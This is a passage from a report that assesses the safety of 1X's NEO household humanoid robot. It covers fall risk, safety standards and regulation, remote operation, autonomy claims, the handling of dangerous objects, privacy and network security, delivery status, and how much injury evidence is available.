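Prather and Keller also note that these rates count only failures of parts and software. A walking robot can fall with every part working, because a rug slid or a dog ran between its legs. They recommend borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, whose engineers separately examine what can go wrong when nothing has broken. As of September 2025, they knew of no test methods for validating a humanoid's balance as a safety function, and they called stability the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards. Yet their table of risks for general home assistants lists privacy,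 over-reliance and cluttered rooms, but not falls.

Other assessments also find that safety standards lag behind the technology. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that standards for humanoids working without barriers were still far from ready. Erikk Cass of the AI data company iMerit told Koetsier that humanoid makers were about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. Cass has a reason to stress this because iMerit sells data services, but the small number of operating hours supports his claim.

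### What the law requires

American law does not require 1X to wait for any of these standards. Most consumer products need no government approval before sale, and there appears to be no mandatory federal standard for humanoid robots. The legal protections mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a product that turns out to be dangerous, companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and people hurt by a robot can sue. A court may consider whether the maker followed a voluntary standard such as ISO 13482, which gives 1X a practical reason to follow it.

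UL 3300, a safety standard for consumer and service robots in the United States and Canada, is one way to certify a robot before sale. It is voluntary for robots in private homes. The IEEE group nevertheless called on UL to develop consumer safety certifications for residential humanoids, which suggests the group did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

Europe is stricter, but how its rules apply to NEO is less clear. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. It also requires an outside body to assess machines that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. 1X lists continuous AI-based calibration for NEO's tendon drive, which might trigger that requirement if a safety function depended on it. But the regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules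 on electrical or radio equipment already cover. Authorities would have to decide whether a walking humanoid is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. If they decided it was, those rules and the EU's general product safety law would still apply.

### NEO's certification status

A brief search found no safety certificate for NEO, no independent safety test and no fall-test data. 1X may have some of these without having published them.

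Other makers have announced certificates that vary in what they cover. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed field testing by a laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency, and names industrial standards as the basis for the company's safety work. Digit nevertheless stayed behind barriers until the fifth generation. *World's First*, a September 2025 press release from the Chinese company AiMOGA Robotics, says its humanoid was the first to achieve full European certification for both hardware and software. At the time, the balance standard had not yet reached a committee draft.

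If 1X announces a certificate for NEO, buyers will need to know which standard it is for and whether the testers tried to make the robot fall. A certificate for the battery and wiring would be useful, but it wouldn't cover what happens when somebody leans on NEO's arm.

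## Remote operators, autonomy and reliability

Software on the robot, a 1X employee working remotely, or the owner with a phone and a VR headset can control NEO's movements. Each makes different mistakes, and the people who can notice those mistakes also differ.

### Who is in control

| Controller | Who sees the room | Who decides | Who could stop a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned models on the robot | The software, and the owner if watching through the app | The software, working from a request or a list of chores | Anyone at home who notices in time |
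| 1X employee (Expert Mode) | The employee, through NEO's cameras | The employee | The employee, or the owner by ending the session |
| Owner, from anywhere | The owner, through NEO's cameras | The owner | The owner, or anyone at home |

1X's company article *NEO Factory* (30 April 2026) describes an onboard Nvidia computer that handles perception, decisions and "safety-critical functions" without relying heavily on the cloud. A dropped internet connection should therefore not stop NEO from detecting a child. 1X also invites owners to leave a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home. An empty home removes the risk of NEO bumping into someone, but it also leaves nobody there to stop slower dangers, such as an overflowing sink or a cloth left on a hot hob.

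For Expert Mode, the owner books a session and a 1X employee puts on a VR headset, a Quest 3 according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X wrote on its order page that the Expert can "remotely supervise" NEO, which suggests that NEO does the chore while someone watches. But when 1X showed NEO to a journalist in October 2025, the operator controlled the robot. The two arrangements fail differently, because a supervisor has to spot the robot's mistake and take over in time, which people do badly when a machine usually gets things right, while someone controlling it directly has to do the whole chore through the headset.

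Operating NEO remotely is hard because the headset shows the room but gives the operator almost no sense of touch. Road to VR compares it to pouring red wine with numb hands. NEO's newer fingertips can sense pressure and slipping, but 1X does not explain whether the operator feels either.

Delay also limits what a remote operator can prevent. If the video and the command take a total of a tenth of a second to travel and the operator takes a quarter of a second to react, NEO, walking at 1.4 m/s, covers about half a metre before it begins to stop. An operator can steer around a toddler on the far side of the room, but if the toddler runs round a corner into NEO's arm, only the padding and the onboard software can help.

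Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, according to 1X. They may never have used a VR headset. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that users can teach NEO new tasks by demonstrating them with a headset and controllers. NEO could learn an owner's careless habits from these demonstrations.

### The Wall Street Journal test

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal published her test of NEO as pre-orders opened in October 2025. An operator in a VR headset controlled the robot for every chore. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took over a minute, and loading three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher took five minutes, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's account of NEO taking two minutes to fold a shirt, nearly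 toppling over while closing the dishwasher and twisting its arm trying to dance the Macarena.

The slowness is not a major safety concern, because slow hands hit with little force. The near-fall matters more because it happened with a human in charge, so Expert Mode doesn't remove the danger of falling. An operator wearing a headset in another building can't feel NEO start to tip, and the robot's own software presumably has to keep it upright whoever is steering. Closing a dishwasher also means pushing against resistance, which is difficult for a robot this light.

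John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, called NEO "nothing but a scam" and did not believe 1X would achieve any practical autonomy with it. He also quoted the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who complained that companies now unveil products before finishing them. Gizmodo called NEO's customers "data-rich guinea pigs". In *first humanoid home robot*, a message to an AI education mailing list, Touretzky (2025) praised Stern's video for raising ethical questions about privacy, safety and the use of remote operators.

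In response, Børnich told Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," and said that anyone buying NEO in 2026 accepts this as a "social contract". The technical argument for collecting the data is sound. When an operator loads a dishwasher, 1X can record what the cameras saw and how the operator moved the robot, then train a neural network to produce similar movements from similar images. Homes vary enormously, so recordings from many of them should help. DroneXL defended 1X on these grounds, compared NEO to early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, and guessed that reliable autonomy might take three to five years.

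The word "scam" seems unfair because 1X let a national newspaper report on the operator and advertises Expert Mode by name. Gruber's doubt about autonomy is more serious. Readers can judge it against Børnich's prediction, reported by Road to VR, that NEO would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped in 2026, though the quality would vary at first.

### What has changed since the test

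The statement on 1X's product page in June 2026 that NEO "works autonomously by default" is not evidence of progress since the pre-order launch, because The NESS (2025) quoted the same sentence on 10 November 2025, within two weeks of that launch. The sentence describes an arrangement in which software tries first and a person steps in for chores NEO doesn't know, which would be true even if NEO knew only one chore.

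1X has made real technical changes to NEO. At launch the robot ran on Redwood, a fairly small neural network with 160 million parameters. According to DroneXL, Redwood combines vision, touch and body movement, and 1X trained it on recordings of remote operation. In early 2026 the company announced the 1X World Model. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next in a scene, and a robot can use those predictions to work out how to act. AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company press release, describes a model that is trained on internet video and then on robot data, and that can attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered. Børnich said it could turn any prompt into new actions "even without prior examples".

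If NEO can learn much of what it needs from existing video, 1X has less reason to collect data in customers' homes. This approach also creates a safety problem, because when NEO attempts something without prior examples, nobody has tested that action before NEO performs it in a customer's home.

1X wrote that the hands it presented in July 2026 would "make data the only barrier to capabilities". The films show them plugging in a charger, zipping a jacket and sorting grapes by colour, but 1X doesn't state in its article whether a person was controlling the hands or how many attempts each film took. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

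By October 2026, Børnich's prediction looked too optimistic. Лазовский, in *Журнал Time назвал 300 лучших изобретений 2026 года. Выбрали 15 самых интересных*, a Russian summary of Time magazine's list of the year's best inventions, reports that NEO can fetch things from other rooms, tidy counters and help with groceries on its own. Folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher still needed Expert Mode. Yet 1X's June product page listed "Put Away Dishes" under "Autonomous". Both could be true if NEO can put away some dishes in some kitchens, so a success rate would be more useful than a list of abilities.

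Independent figures on how often NEO completes chores successfully do not appear to be public, nor do detailed reports from owners. NEO would need a very high success rate to be good enough for housework.

If NEO handled each dish with 96% reliability and each attempt were independent, it would unload 20 dishes without a failure only 44% of the time. Many failures would be harmless, such as a cup left on the counter, but others would leave broken glass on the floor. A success rate also doesn't capture some dangers, because a robot could complete its task by putting a carving knife on a low shelf.

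### Kettles and knives

In 2025 Børnich said that NEO could not pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. This restriction was sensible, but the tasks that 1X listed for the new hands in July 2026 include pouring tea from a kettle and using a screwdriver. A screwdriver isn't sharp like a knife, but it could still seriously injure an eye.

1X does not appear to have announced a change to the rule. The company may have dropped it because the new hands are waterproof and more precise. Alternatively, the rule may apply only to customers' robots and not to 1X's own demonstrations, or the tea may have been cold. These possibilities have very different consequences for a family with small children.

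How any current rule against handling dangerous objects is enforced depends on who controls NEO. In Expert Mode, 1X can tell its employees not to pick up knives, and Stern mentioned controls over what an operator may do. An owner piloting NEO is harder to restrain. When NEO acts alone, its software has to recognise the forbidden object every time. Knives are visible unless other cutlery covers them, but heat usually isn't. 1X describes fingertips that measure pressure, contact location and sideways force, but it mentions no temperature sensor. A kettle that boiled a minute ago can look like a cold one, so NEO would have to remember that someone had switched it on, or assume that every kettle is hot.

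The restriction also conflicts with the chores, since a dishwasher that has just finished contains hot plates and probably a few sharp knives. Training on internet video could worsen the conflict, because people in such videos often chop onions and drain pasta, so a model would have to learn 1X's rule from another source.

Even when NEO handles nothing hot or sharp, how gently it moves has little to do with whether its actions are sensible. It could gently do the simple jobs that Jang and colleagues promised from the first day and still let in a burglar, bring an 85-year-old the wrong pills, or turn off the lights while someone is on the stairs.

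### Privacy and remote access

1X has promised to limit what its employees can see. The Robot Report describes "no-go" zones that NEO will not enter and software that blurs people's faces. Owners choose when sessions happen. According to AiNews, they must also consent each time an Expert connects and can end a session at any time, and the lights in NEO's ear rings change colour while someone is controlling it remotely. Gizmodo reports that 1X says all its Experts are employees physically present in the United States.

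Some of these measures also improve physical safety. A no-go zone around a nursery keeps NEO away from the cot, provided the robot tracks its own position accurately. The ear rings change colour to show a babysitter that a person is in control, although it is unclear whether they do so when that person is the owner. Being able to end a session is useful, but 1X doesn't appear to explain what NEO does next if it is holding a full saucepan.

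Blurring people in the operator's view could make remote operation less safe. An operator who can't see a child's face can't tell that the child is frightened or in pain. Road to VR's description suggests that NEO might blur whole people, which would make it harder to see where their fingers are. 1X could reduce this problem by having the robot detect people in the unblurred image and keep its hands away from them.

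It is also unclear how much privacy an owner can keep. AiNews reports that NEO runs locally by default, stores no personal data and lets owners opt out of all data sharing. That is hard to reconcile with Børnich's social contract, although he also described a sliding scale. On that scale, customers who share more data get a more useful robot, but visitors and children don't get to choose how much to share.

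Remote access makes network security a matter of physical safety. An intruder who got into NEO could watch a family, as with a home camera, but could also make the robot walk around the house, open the front door or turn on the cooker. This might not take any hacking skill if, for example, a former partner still knows the password. 1X lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections for NEO, and because the robots receive common software updates, one flaw could affect thousands of homes at once. Something similar has happened with robot vacuums, which are less dangerous. Fortune linked Merritt's article to a story about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of them.

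Good passwords and encryption help, but limiting what any remote user can do is stronger protection. If a separate safety controller inside NEO capped its speed and force, and nobody could change those caps over the network, an intruder could not make the robot hit someone any harder than an Expert could. The caps would also protect people from an honest operator's mistakes, but they would not stop an intruder from using NEO to open the door.

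### Deliveries and the record in homes

At launch, 1X promised priority delivery in 2026 to customers who paid the full $20,000, with rented robots to follow. 1X says customers booked 10,000 NEOs in five days, though a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. On 30 April 2026 it announced full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California, and told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later. The first robots went to its own staff for development and testing at home. *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility* (Oitzman, 2026) also reported that the factory was supplying robots for research and internal home tests, and that shipments to the public had not yet begun.

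In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for delivery to the first private customers. In July, Mielnik (2026) gave a similar date in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. The autumn reports conflict. On 25 October, the headline of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, with the awkward catch that an operator in a VR headset controls NEO. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and wrote that Børnich had promised to get it into homes by the end of the year.

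Koetsier's account is more convincing, because an article can describe NEO as on sale without any customer having received one. By early November, there was no clear evidence that a paying customer had a NEO at home. The July figures for the new hands also suggest small numbers of robots. By that month, 1X had made hundreds of hands, enough for a few hundred robots at most. It had capacity for 10,000 hands in 2026, enough for 5,000 robots, or half the number customers had booked.

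Delays are common in humanoid robotics, and they may be good for safety. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk blamed hands, durability and AI for the delay. It is better for a company to keep testing robots in its employees' homes until they work than to ship them on time whether or not they do.

Neither Oitzman nor Koetsier mentions an injury or a recall involving NEO, but neither was investigating the robot's safety record. WHYY's *The rise of personal robots* reports that a Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about as much as NEO, accidentally kicked a child in the stomach during a martial arts routine. The accident shows that a robot of this size can strike a bystander while carrying out a planned movement, although NEO isn't built to perform martial arts.

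An injury-free record among employees would be weak evidence that NEO is safe for ordinary families. Employees know how the robot behaves and probably stand clear when it wobbles, and 1X has not said how many of them have small children or frail parents at home. Employee use is also too limited to show that injuries would be rare. If 100 employees each ran NEO for two hours a day for six months without an injury, those 36,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one per 12,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots working two hours a day would injure about 600 people a year.
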